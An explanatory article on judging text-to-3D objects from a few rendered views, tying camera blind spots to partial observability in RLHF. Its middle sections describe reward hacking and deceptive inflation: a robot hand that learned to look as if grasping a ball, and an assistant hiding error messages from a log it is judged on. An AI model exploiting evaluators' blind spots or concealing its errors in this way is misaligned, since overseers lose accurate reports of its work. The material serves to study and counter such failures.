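# Judging 3D objects from rendered views when the evaluator sees only projections

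## What does a judge see when it scores a 3D object from pictures?

A text-to-3D model turns a written description, such as "a wooden chair with a slatted back", into a coloured 3D object that a person can rotate on a screen or place in a game, a film or a robot simulator. Many research groups now improve these models by having a second program, the judge, grade the objects they produce, then training the models towards whatever earned high grades. In much of this work, the judge receives only a handful of pictures of each object, which software renders from chosen camera positions.

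Judges score 3D objects from pictures because captioned images are abundant, while good 3D data is scarce. *Nabla-R2D3* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason good judges for 3D objects hardly exist, and uses judges that other groups built for flat images. The practice predates current training methods. In 2022, Dream Fields adjusted one shape at a time until pictures of it from random cameras scored well under CLIP, a network that measures how closely an image fits a caption.

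A picture of a solid object always omits at least the far side and the inside. An evaluator works under partial observability when its evidence does not fully determine what it is evaluating. People who oversee AI systems face the same problem when they can inspect only part of the systems' work. 3D generation is a convenient setting for studying this problem because the whole object is stored on disk, so anyone who doubts a score can add a camera and check what the original views missed.

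### The object and the camera

*3D Scene Generation*, a survey by Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), describes the three object formats that matter here. A mesh is a surface of flat faces, usually triangles, that share edges and corners. A neural radiance field is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a density and a colour; software makes a picture by adding up those values along the ray behind each pixel. Gaussian splats are many soft ellipsoidal blobs, each with its own centre, extent, colour and opacity, that software projects onto the picture.

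What a set of pictures can hide depends partly on the 3D object's format. A mesh with a painted surface has the same paint colour from every camera position, apart from lighting effects. In a radiance field, the colour can change with the viewing direction. It can also change in the usual kind of splat, where each blob carries coefficients for a colour that varies with the angle, according to the survey *Reconstructing 4D Spatial Intelligence* (2025). This is useful for showing varnish, which gleams only from some angles, but it also allows the same backrest to look brown from the left and white from the right.

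A rendered view depends on the camera's position and its field of view, which is the angle the lens takes in. Azimuth is the camera's angle around the object, usually with zero at the front. Elevation is its angle above or below the horizontal, and distance is measured to the object's centre. *Scaling Versatile 3D Assets Editing with a Million-Scale Dataset* (2026) uses ten test views. All the cameras are 1.8 units from the object and have a field of view of 49 degrees, so each picture covers a square about 1.64 units across at the object's centre. Eight are spaced 45 degrees apart around the object at an elevation of 10 degrees. The other two face the front, at elevations of plus and minus 30 degrees. If plus means up, as it usually does, only one of the ten cameras views the object from below.

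The camera distribution is the rule, fixed or random, for choosing the cameras. A render, or view, is a picture that software computes for one camera.

### From pictures to a score

Write z for the object and c for the camera. The rendering function g takes both and returns a picture, g(z, c). The judge R takes a picture, usually with the prompt beside it, and returns a number. What remains is to get from several numbers to one score for the object, and the usual assumption is that an average will do. For n cameras:

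S(z) = [ R(g(z, c₁)) + R(g(z, c₂)) + … + R(g(z, cₙ)) ] / n

A view-based reward is a training score that depends on the object only through its renders. In the *Nabla-R2D3* paper, Liu and colleagues call the step from a 2D to a 3D reward "a common assumption in the text-to-3D literature". But their main equation averages the logarithms of the scores, which amounts to a geometric mean, so a single bad picture lowers the overall score more than it would with a plain average.

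Under either rule, two different objects get the same score if every camera in use produces the same picture of both. A larger network or better training data can improve how R scores those pictures, but R will still give both objects the same score.

In *OuroReward*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train TRELLIS, an open 3D generator that refines random noise into an object, in this setup over 12 steps. Given the chair prompt, TRELLIS makes eight chairs, each from different noise. Software then renders six pictures of each chair at 512 by 512 pixels, giving 48 pictures for the prompt.

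HyperScore, one of the two judges in *OuroReward*, was trained on people's ratings of 1,280 generated meshes (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking and Learning Multi-Dimensional Quality Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation*). CLIP cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. HyperScore weights the patches by how relevant they are to the prompt and to the quality being graded, adds them up, and turns the sum into a grade. It does this four times per chair, once each for fit with the prompt, geometry, texture and overall quality.

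Unlike the textbook average, HyperScore pools patches from all six pictures before it grades. For the older image scores in their comparison, Zhang and colleagues graded each view and averaged the results. The pooled grade still depends only on six pictures and a prompt, so the point about identical pictures applies to it too. Even the *geometry* grade comes from ordinary coloured renders, without depth measurements or surface data.

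### How the score trains the generator

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward instead of by example. Here the generator is the policy, the judge's score is the reward, and training makes outputs with high reward more likely. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that starts from human feedback. People rank or rate outputs, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores without further human input. HyperScore is a reward model in this sense.

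Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular algorithm and one of the two main ones in the *OuroReward* experiments. It compares several outputs for the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward from each output's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*). If the eight chairs score 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.4, 3.6, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 (invented numbers), the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The best chair then gets an advantage of about +1.67 and the worst about −1.67. The update makes the steps that led to the best chair more probable and the steps that led to the worst less probable.

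In the basic form of GRPO for image-like generators, the reward arrives only once, at the end, so every refinement step of a chair gets the same credit. The reward contains no information about which leg was crooked. If the 4.0 chair also has a torn underside that no picture shows, the update reinforces the steps that produced the tear along with the rest.

Other methods also work out how the score would change if each pixel changed, and trace this back through the renderer into the generator's weights. *Nabla-R2D3* does this, as does the two-view method described below. This provides more information than the score alone, and training usually needs fewer steps, but a part of the chair that changes no pixel contributes nothing to the calculation.

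### How few pictures recent methods use

Six views per object is fairly generous for training. Cui and colleagues use fewer when they choose which prompts to train on. For that step, they make four objects per prompt instead of eight and render each in three views at 256 by 256 pixels. This halves both the views and the resolution, leaving an eighth of the pixels per object. They argue that this smaller set of pictures keeps the main features of shape and appearance, which seems plausible for ranking prompts but less so for noticing a hairline gap between a leg and a seat.

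In *Text-to-3D by Stitching a Multi-View Reconstruction Network to a Video Generator*, Narnhofer, Bhat and colleagues (2025) use the sparsest of the recent set-ups. A video generator works in a compressed code, which a decoder turns into frames. A multi-view reconstruction network works out a scene's 3D layout from several photographs. The researchers remove the reconstruction network's front layers and connect the rest to the video generator's code through a single linear layer, at the depth where a linear map fits best. A text prompt then produces a code, which the combined model turns into Gaussian splats or a map of 3D points.

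To make the video generator and the 3D half of the system work together, Narnhofer and colleagues train the generator on a reward with three parts. The first scores the ordinary video frames for quality and fit with the prompt. The second scores renders of the 3D result the same way. The third compares each frame with the render from the same camera and subtracts points for differences. Scoring every frame would take too much computation, so they compute all three parts on only two sampled views.

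Although the judge sees only two views per object at a time, it may cover many viewpoints over a long training run if the views are redrawn at each step, as "sampled" suggests. A generator that regularly botches one side would then lose points for it some of the time. But the two views come from frames of the generated video, with camera positions estimated by the reconstruction network, so the judge sees the object only from positions the video's camera took. If the video never goes behind a chair, for example, the judge will never see the chair from behind.

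*Nabla-R2D3* handles the cameras separately from the generator. Liu and colleagues start with four cameras at the front, left, back and right, tilt them up or down by at most 20 degrees, and shift them sideways by random offsets of up to 60 degrees. The views can therefore come from any azimuth, but never from overhead.

Testing can use more pictures than training because researchers test an object once, while training grades objects repeatedly. *ITS3D* (2025), which spends extra computation during generation, renders 120 views of each object for one of its test scores. The judge in *OuroReward* gets six, and the stitching method uses two. Human judges may see even more. In the user study for *Scaling Versatile 3D Assets Editing with a Million-Scale Dataset*, participants opened each object in an interactive viewer.

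Cui and colleagues classify judges into three groups. Image scorers and multimodal language models both work from renders, while the third group uses the 3D data directly. Image scorers are popular in training partly because they take roughly a tenth of a second per object, while language models take ten to a thousand times as long.

### Four ways a fault can escape

Six cameras sit on a ring around the chair, one every 60 degrees, each a little above seat height. The underside of the seat is a torn shell. Anyone who tipped the chair over would notice at once, but all six cameras look down on the seat, so none of the pictures shows the damage. This is an unsampled-view fault, meaning one that is visible from outside the object but not from any of the cameras used. It is the easiest of the four kinds of fault to expose, because adding one camera near the floor would reveal it.

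Adding cameras doesn't help with a fault inside the object, because no outside camera can see it. A chair's seat may look like a solid plank but contain a void, or a loose lump of material that touches nothing. *Nabla-R2D3* lists "no supervision for shape inner structures" among its limitations and notes that older methods built on 2D pictures share this one. Whether the hidden flaw matters depends on how the object is used. Nobody will notice it in a game, but a 3D printer, or a simulator that computes the chair's weight from its volume, will give a wrong result.

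A cross-view fault becomes apparent only when someone compares pictures. For example, an object might have one upright panel with a seat on each side, and be rendered by just two cameras, front and back. Both pictures show a chair facing the viewer. Each looks fine alone, but a chair cannot face both ways. When a generator repeats the front of an object, often a face, on several sides, researchers call it the Janus problem. A camera at the side would reveal the double chair in a single picture, but splats whose colour changes with the viewing direction are harder to catch. If the backrest is brown from the left and white from the right, each picture can show a plausible chair however many cameras there are, and a judge that scores pictures separately and averages the scores will miss the fault.

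A judge that takes all the pictures together could, in principle, do better. HyperScore's pooled sum contains patches from every view, so two fronts on an object could affect it. Any effect would be indirect, though, because the sum doesn't record which camera each patch came from. Narnhofer and colleagues instead compare video frames with renders. If the frames contradict one another, a single 3D shape will be hard to match to them all, but splats that change colour by angle may make this easier than one would hope.

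The last fault is masked geometry, in which a wrong shape is in full view of the camera but its colours make it look right. Suppose the prompt asked for a slatted back, and the generator made a flat board painted with dark stripes and a little shading along the edges. From most angles, the stripes look like gaps. Liu and colleagues built a reward to counter this fault. It uses surface normals, the directions in which patches of the surface face, which software can render as a picture. A second network predicts the normals from the coloured picture, and the reward is higher when its prediction agrees with the true normals. For the painted board, the network would presumably predict slats with edges, but the true normals would be those of a flat surface, so the reward would drop. The method depends on how good the network's predictions are.

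Which category a fault belongs to depends on where the cameras are. If they move to show the torn underside, it changes from an unsampled-view fault to an ordinary visible one. The categories also leave out bad judgement about visible faults. In one example from Cui and colleagues, for the prompt "A stool beside a wooden table", training with GRPO improved the fit with the prompt but left the stool's legs fractured. The fractures are visible in the render, so a better judge could catch them from the same pictures, whereas catching the torn underside would require another view. Either kind of failure can lead to reward hacking, in which the training score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

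### Unsampled directions and unseen surfaces

A direction without a camera isn't necessarily a blind spot, because cameras at other angles may show the same surface. Suppose four cameras surround a chair at azimuths of 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. None is straight behind the chair, at 180 degrees, but the cameras at 135 and 225 degrees both show the back of the backrest at a slant of 45 degrees. The backrest appears at about 71 percent of the width it would have from straight behind (the cosine of 45 degrees), but a hole in it would still be easy to spot.

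A judge can see a piece of surface only if a straight line runs from some camera to it without hitting anything on the way. *GAP3D* (2026) checks this by spreading 5,000 points over an object's surface, placing four candidate cameras at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and casting rays from each camera to the points. It then picks the single view with the most visible points. Casting the same rays from all of a judge's cameras would identify the points that no camera reaches, which make up the true blind area.

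A camera 1.8 units from the centre of a ball with radius 0.5 sees about 36 percent of the surface. This is less than half because the lines of sight spread out from a point. Two cameras on exactly opposite sides see about 72 percent, the most that two cameras at that distance can see. They miss a band around the middle that makes up the other 28 percent or so.

A chair is harder to cover with pictures than a ball because its parts block each other from view. A camera at the right azimuth can still miss the front of a rear leg if a front leg is in the way. A second camera a few degrees to the side may then help more than one in a completely different direction.

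A surface can also be in view but too foreshortened for a judge to see its details. The editing paper's eight ring cameras, at an elevation of 10 degrees, all show the top of the seat, but its depth appears at only about 17 percent of what an overhead camera would show. A crack that runs from side to side across the seat and is four pixels wide from above would be less than one pixel wide in the front view. The extra front camera at plus 30 degrees would show it two pixels wide.

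## What does training reward when the judge sees only part of the result?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the procedure. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that comes closer to the goal, and the robot trains on a reward model fitted to those picks. With this method, a simulated figure learned to backflip from about 900 picks, which took the evaluator less than an hour. The hand, however, learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

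A single camera records no depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around one. The evaluators knew what a grasp was, but they could judge only how the clips looked, so the robot learned to make its hand appear to grasp the ball. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge distance.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general account of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They ask what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what the policy did. RLHF is the family of methods used on the robot hand.

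### How the result looks to the evaluator

Call everything that happened s, for instance the positions of the hand and the ball throughout a clip. The return G(s) is what this is really worth to the evaluator. She sees only an observation O(s), here the video. From the video she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each thing that might have happened. The clip's worth in her eyes is the average return over those possibilities:

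G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and a miss 0. If the evaluator watches a clip and is 80 percent sure that the hand grasped the ball, the clip's G_obs is 0.8, even if the hand never touched the ball.

Her feedback consists of choices between two clips. Lang and colleagues assume that she tends to pick the one with the higher G_obs, and does so more reliably when the difference is large:

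P(she picks s₁ over s₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂)]))

With β = 1, a difference of 1 makes her pick the better-looking clip 73 percent of the time. Standard RLHF runs this calculation backwards and turns the 73 percent into a difference of 1, but it treats this as a difference in what happened rather than in what she thinks happened. With enough choices it recovers G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. The policy then learns to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs over its behaviour, instead of the real aim, J, the average of G. Real people's choices are noisier than the formula assumes, so Lang and colleagues expect results in practice to be at least as bad as their theory predicts.

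For a 3D generator, s becomes the finished object z, and O(z) is the set of renders. G(z) is how good the whole object is for the person who will use it, and the judge's score S(z) replaces G_obs. The belief B is whatever the judge assumes about the parts the renders don't show. A scoring network has no explicit belief like this, but if it gives a chair with a torn underside the same score as an intact one, it behaves like an evaluator who assumes that undersides are fine.

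### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a result. The overestimation error is E⁺ = max(G_obs − G, 0), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(G − G_obs, 0). Averaging each error over everything a policy produces gives two numbers, which Lang and colleagues compare with those of a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the reference policy, it looks better to the evaluator (higher J_obs) and the evaluator overrates it more (higher average overestimation error). For example, suppose an AI assistant installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. If the evaluator underestimates the chance of this when the log shows no errors, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

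In overjustification, the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return J, so it has sacrificed true return to make a good impression. In a variant of the software example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a sceptical evaluator suspects that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

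Deceptive inflation occurs in 3D when a generator loses no points for a torn underside because the judge never sees it. Overjustification could occur if a judge sees chairs from the front and marks them down whenever the front legs hide the rear ones. A generator could learn to splay the rear legs outwards until they show. The judge would then underrate its chairs less, but the chairs would be worse.

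Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" for any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, a definition borrowed from the philosophical literature that does not require a plan. In one of their examples, the policy sometimes starts in a bad state that it did nothing to cause, and it learns to give up some reward to make the episode look as if it had started elsewhere. A 3D generator can end up producing faults on the side away from the cameras without having any internal model of the judge.

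### Why at least one of them must occur

The central theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same events always produce the same observation. Under this assumption, Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that does not maximise J_obs.

The proof is short. For any s, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaged over a policy's output, this becomes:

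average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy favoured by training has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the favoured policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower J is called overjustification.

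Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They call J_obs − J the evaluation error. When training favors a worse policy, the evaluation error must rise by at least as much as the true return falls.

This holds for any two functions G and G_obs. The proof doesn't depend on cameras or beliefs, so the result also applies to a judge that sees a stool's fractured leg in full view and still gives the stool a good grade. Only experiments can show how large the loss is and how often trained 3D generators behave this way.

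When a judge sees only part of the result, getting better at judging the same pictures may not help. A small example from Lang and colleagues carries over to chairs. Suppose a generator has three options. It can aim for a sound chair, which comes out visibly broken one time in twenty. It can aim for a hollow shell that looks identical from the judge's cameras and never comes out visibly broken. Or it can make a visibly broken chair every time. If the judge scores the good-looking picture higher than the broken one, the shell gets the highest average score. If the judge scores the broken picture higher, the broken chair does. The sound chair can at best tie with the others, when both pictures score the same.

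### Dividing effort between front and back

The quality lost to a limited view is easy to calculate in a simple case. A generator has one unit of effort to divide between an object's front and its back. "Effort" can stand for anything scarce, such as network capacity or the number of triangles in the mesh. The quality of each side is the square root of the effort it receives, and the object's total quality is the sum of the two. An even split gives each side a quality of about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, the highest possible.

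Suppose the judge sees only the front and assumes 0.5 for the back. It then gives 1.21 to an object with effort split evenly between front and back, which is really worth 1.41. Training instead rewards putting all the effort into the front, because the judge scores that object at 1.5 even though it is worth only 1.0. Overestimation rises from 0 to 0.5 along with the apparent score, so this is deceptive inflation. It is also overjustification, because underestimation falls from 0.21 to 0 while the true worth falls. The signed evaluation error rises by 0.71, from −0.21 to 0.5, which is more than the 0.41 of worth lost.

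The labels depend on what the judge assumes about the back. If it assumes 0.8, the same lopsided object is a case of deceptive inflation only. If it assumes 0, the object is a case of overjustification only. Training rewards the same thing in every case, because adding a fixed amount to every object's score cannot change which object scores highest. A more sceptical judge would therefore not stop the generator from neglecting the back here, since scepticism helps only if the generator can do something to reduce it.

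Now let the judge see one side at random, drawn after the object is finished, and assume 0.5 for the other. If the front gets a share x of the effort and the judge sees the back with probability p, the average score is:

(1 − p) × √x + p × √(1 − x) + 0.5

This is highest when the front's and back's shares are in the ratio (1 − p)² to p².

| Chance of seeing the back | Highest-scoring split, front to back | Average score | True worth |
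|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 to 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.99 to 0.01 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 0.9 to 0.1 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 0.5 to 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.41 |

Letting the judge see the back a quarter of the time recovers almost two thirds of the lost worth. But the average score falls as the true worth rises, so ranking these four set-ups by their final training scores would put them in the reverse order of their true worth.

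At 25 percent, the score is nearly accurate (1.29 against 1.26), although the object is still 0.15 short of the best one. A score can be roughly accurate for a generator's final output even if training on it pushed the generator in the wrong direction. Lang and colleagues make a similar point with small examples in which the evaluator underrates a suboptimal policy or overrates an optimal one.

These figures depend heavily on the square root, which makes the first bit of effort on the back raise its quality a lot. If quality were effort to the power of 0.9, which is closer to a straight line, the back would get less than one part in 50,000 of the effort when the judge saw it a quarter of the time. Real camera views also overlap, so a single probability cannot describe how well a random camera distribution covers an object.

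Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general result about an agent that divides a limited budget of effort among many qualities, with diminishing returns, when the evaluation covers only some of them. The unevaluated qualities never get more effort than they would under the best allocation, and usually get less, so the total value is lower. They credit the core idea to the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

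Their model also allows for an agent driven partly by the score and partly by the real goal. If the two count equally, the front-only judge produces a split of 0.8 to 0.2, and the object is worth 1.34 instead of 1.0. This is probably closer to 3D practice, since a generator has usually learned from whole objects before anyone trains it on a judge's scores. Wang and Huang also note that the neglect is milder when work on one quality improves another. This may well apply to a network that uses the same weights to shape the front and rear legs of a chair.

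Their argument that a single overall score gives control over only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator, seems too strong. In the front-and-back case, a single score that adds up the true quality of both sides is highest at the even split, so the damage comes from leaving out the back rather than from using a single score.

### Where a 3D generator departs from the theory

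Lang and colleagues write about sequences of events, but the theorem also applies to a finished object, because the proof doesn't depend on time. We can treat the object as a sequence with one state.

Random cameras are a more serious departure, because the theorem assumes deterministic observations. Fixed cameras satisfy this assumption, since the same object always gives the same pictures. Random cameras violate it, which invalidates the step where RLHF infers scores from choices. Suppose two chairs differ by 4 points from one camera and by 0 from another, and each camera is used half the time, so the average difference is 2. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the better chair 98 percent of the time from the first camera and 50 percent from the second, or 74 percent overall. Inferring the score difference from that 74 percent gives only about 1.05.

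Many 3D generators avoid this step because the judge returns a score directly and training raises the average score over whichever cameras are sampled, so J_obs is the training objective by construction. The rest of the proof does not need deterministic observations or a perfectly optimised generator, so the conclusion still holds. If training raises a generator's average score but lowers the true worth of its objects, the trained generator must show at least one of the two failures relative to the generator before training.

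Overestimation is a difference between G_obs and G, which only makes sense if both use the same scale. Measuring it therefore requires first deciding how a judge's grade of, say, 3.6 converts into usefulness to the person who ordered the chair.

### What feedback leaves undecided

Part of the problem with standard RLHF is that it treats the evaluator as if she saw everything. Lang and colleagues ask whether the learning program could be used to infer what she values if its designers knew exactly what she sees and believes, and built this into the program.

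The evaluator's choices could identify the true return G only up to an ambiguity, the set of functions that can be added to G without changing any of her choices. A function belongs to this set if it averages to zero under her belief for every observation she might receive, and if it could arise from adding up rewards for individual states. The set is written ker B ∩ im Γ, where B averages a function under her belief for each observation and Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for a whole sequence.

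In the front-and-back example, suppose the evaluator always sees the front and expects the back to have a quality of 0.5. She then expects the function "quality of the back minus 0.5" to average zero, whatever the front looks like. The program could add ten times this function to G, or subtract it, and predict exactly the same choices. Her feedback therefore can't rule out the subtracted version, in which a worse back makes a better object, as the objective the program maximises.

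The ambiguity can sometimes disappear when a task unfolds over time. In the example with the overly long logs, it disappears because the return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states, and no function that is invisible to the evaluator has that form. With a single static object, however, any function of the object is a possible reward. So if the cameras are fixed and two different objects produce the same pictures, some ambiguity always remains unless the designers assume more about what the evaluator values.

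Lang and colleagues also prove that belief modelling tolerates small mistakes when the ambiguity is zero. The error in the inferred return is at most the size of the designers' mistake about the evaluator's belief, multiplied by the size of G and by a polynomial that depends on how clearly her belief separates one possible return from another. When it barely separates them, the polynomial can be enormous, so the bound can be large even if the mistake is small. For a static object with fixed cameras, the zero-ambiguity condition fails without further assumptions.

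Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling on four versions of the software example, using a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four. RLHF that accounted for the evaluator's limited view learned the best policy in three, but still hid errors in the fourth, where the theory predicts leftover ambiguity. The theory also predicts ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

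### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

One objection to this remedy is that nobody knows B. B differs from person to person, and no one has a probability in mind for every possible state of a complicated world. Lang and colleagues raise both points and suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this suggestion. It describes an outcome by the strength of each relevant feature, and a belief by the strengths the evaluator thinks are present. In one example, a person reviews pieces of computer code and misses a security hole in one of them, so her feedback is compatible with a reward for security holes. Adding a single piece of code in which she does spot a hole removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the hole in the other piece. The 3D equivalent would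 be to show her a few chairs from below to learn how much she minds a tear, and then apply the answer to chairs she sees only from above.

Another of their examples is a flat version of the robot hand. A hand and a button each occupy one square of a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees edge-on from below. When the hand and the button are in the same column, she cannot tell whether they are in the same square. If the reward for pressing could take any form, her feedback doesn't fully determine it, because a layout and its mirror image look the same to her but might have different values. If the designers may assume that she doesn't care about the scene's orientation, her feedback is enough to determine the reward.

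The same kind of assumption would settle the front-and-back case. If a flaw is equally bad on either side, the judge's reactions to the front also show how much she values the back. That assumption is reasonable for a stool but less so for a statue, whose face matters more than the back of its head.

Designers may not need her exact belief model either. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such models from the internal features of large pretrained networks but have not tried it.

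Even a perfect inference of what the evaluator values is useful only if it is applied to the whole object, including the parts she never saw. In RLHF as Lang and colleagues describe it, the learning program has the full record available for this. A view-based reward takes only the renders as input, so a 3D training set-up would have to compute at least part of its reward from the object itself to benefit from belief modelling.

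### Knowing the policy, or checking the full record

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew exactly which policy she was judging and reasoned perfectly, but they set this case aside as unrealistic. She would value the object at 1.0 if she knew that the generator puts all its effort into the front, because she would assume 0 for the back, and at 1.41 if she knew that it splits its effort evenly.

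In a related result, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a person who knows an AI assistant's policy can hold well-calibrated beliefs even while the assistant is obscuring her view. The paper also proves that an assistant with exactly her goals must sometimes obscure her view, for instance when that is the only way to communicate something only the assistant has observed. A hidden part therefore doesn't by itself prove that something has gone wrong. But a 3D generator has no such information to communicate, and a torn underside benefits no one.

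Under group relative policy optimization, training would still shift effort toward the fronts of objects even if the judge correctly estimated the average quality of their backs. A judge that sees only the fronts will assign the same value to every back in a group, and that value cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. Objects with better fronts therefore still receive higher scores than the rest of the group.

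Li and colleagues object that belief modelling requires someone to write down the possible beliefs by hand, which is unworkable for open-ended tasks. They add a second model, a monitor, that reads the full record of the agent's actions and flags deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation against the record. The monitor is rewarded for correct accusations and penalized for false accusations and missed deceptions, while the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms an accusation. With a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent is honest at every equilibrium. This still holds if the verifier makes moderate errors, provided the penalty is large enough.

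In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0 percent at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. Success without deception was 15.3 percent higher than with the strongest alternative on a search task and 39.8 percent higher on a shopping task.

For 3D objects, the full record is the object file. A monitor could search it for a torn underside, and a verifier could confirm the tear by rendering that one spot. In the front-and-back example, a penalty of just over 0.29 on the lopsided object would make the even split score higher. The theorem requires more than 0.71, because the penalty must exceed the whole rise in evaluation error. The hard part is now getting the verifier to recognise a fault once someone points to it, which is easy for a hole in a mesh but harder for a badly proportioned leg.

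Lang and colleagues also mention mixing many partial evaluations that take little effort with a few complete ones that take much more. Inspecting the outside of a 3D object more fully doesn't take much effort, since it mostly means rendering more views. But even a complete view doesn't show how the object will perform in use. *RLHS* (2025) separates partial observability from the problem of people mispredicting how an AI system's output will serve them later. A judge could see every surface of a chair, inside and out, and still be wrong about whether it will hold a person's weight.

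## Why do some generators put a face on every side of an object?

In the front-and-back example, a judge that saw each side half the time was enough to stop the generator from neglecting the back. From 2022 on, many text-to-3D methods placed their cameras at random all around the object, yet the animals they made often had faces on several sides. This is called the Janus problem, and it is the best-documented cross-view fault. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D*, Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues (2024) inspected 100 objects per method by hand. They found the problem in 69 of the 100 objects made with DreamFusion, the method that started this line of work. Their count includes extra or missing body parts, such as a corgi's third ear.

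### Score distillation

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, introduced score distillation, the technique behind most of these methods. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from captioned pictures. The image model itself never changes. The object starts as a random radiance field and goes through the same loop thousands of times:

1. Software renders the object from a random camera.
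2. It adds a random amount of noise to the picture.
3. The image model takes the noisy picture and the prompt, and predicts the noise.
4. Subtracting the noise that was really there from the prediction gives a correction for each pixel, which makes the picture more likely under the image model.
5. The software traces this correction back through the renderer to the object's parameters, then picks a new camera.

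In symbols, the gradient for the object's parameters θ is:

average of w(t) × (ε̂ − ε) × ∂x/∂θ

Here x is the render, ε the added noise, ε̂ the predicted noise, t the noise level and w(t) a weight. The average runs over cameras, noise levels and noise samples. Equivalently, removing the predicted noise leaves a cleaned-up target picture, and the update pulls the render towards it. If the prompt is "a corgi" and the object is still a brown blob, the target might have a faint snout, and the updates then add one to the object.

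Score distillation optimises one object per prompt rather than training a generator, which took about 1.5 GPU-hours per object with DreamFusion in tests by Fei and colleagues. An image model serves as the evaluator, and the optimisation changes the object in whatever way makes its rendered views more likely under that model.

Poole and colleagues tried to stop colours from hiding poor geometry by randomly replacing the object's colours with white during optimisation. A flat board with a squirrel painted on it would then no longer look like a squirrel. This doesn't help against a second face modelled in the shape, because it still looks like a face in white.

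### How good pictures add up to a bad object

Four cameras around a correct model of a dog's head produce one picture of the face, two profiles and one picture of the back of the head. If the image model assigns a higher likelihood to a dog's face than to the back of its head, putting a second face on the back raises the score of that picture and lowers the other scores only slightly. Adding faces to the two sides has the same effect.

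The joins between the faces do not always reveal the fault. In *Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, Hong, Ahn and Kim (2023) observed that the faces sometimes blend so smoothly that the picture from every angle looks reasonable.

Placing cameras at random all around the object therefore doesn't prevent repeated faces. It solves the problem of unsampled views, but it also adds more viewpoints from which a face scores well. The total score is still an average of separate scores for each picture, so no part of it depends on two pictures at once.

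A judge that scores each picture separately could still catch the extra faces if it were given each camera's position and what should be visible from there. To supply this information, score distillation methods add "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the prompt according to the camera's position. The result depends on how well the image model follows those words.

### Image models prefer fronts

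In *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, for images of pandas, lions and peacocks from different sides. Only 14.6 percent of the "back view" images and 42.0 percent of the "side view" images were acceptable. Some of the rejected images may have shown the right side but looked unrealistic.

The likely reason is that people mostly photograph things from the front. For *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 images from LAION-2B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and sorted them by viewpoint with a CLIP-based classifier. Front views clearly dominated. They call this evidence preliminary, and CLIP may be better at recognising fronts than backs.

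An earlier paper by the same team, *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2024), provides more direct evidence. The team recorded the target pictures during score distillation. The cameras faced the front, side and back equally often, but the targets showed these views in a ratio of about 2 to 1 to 1. The team also found that the word "back" had less influence on the image as the prompt grew longer.

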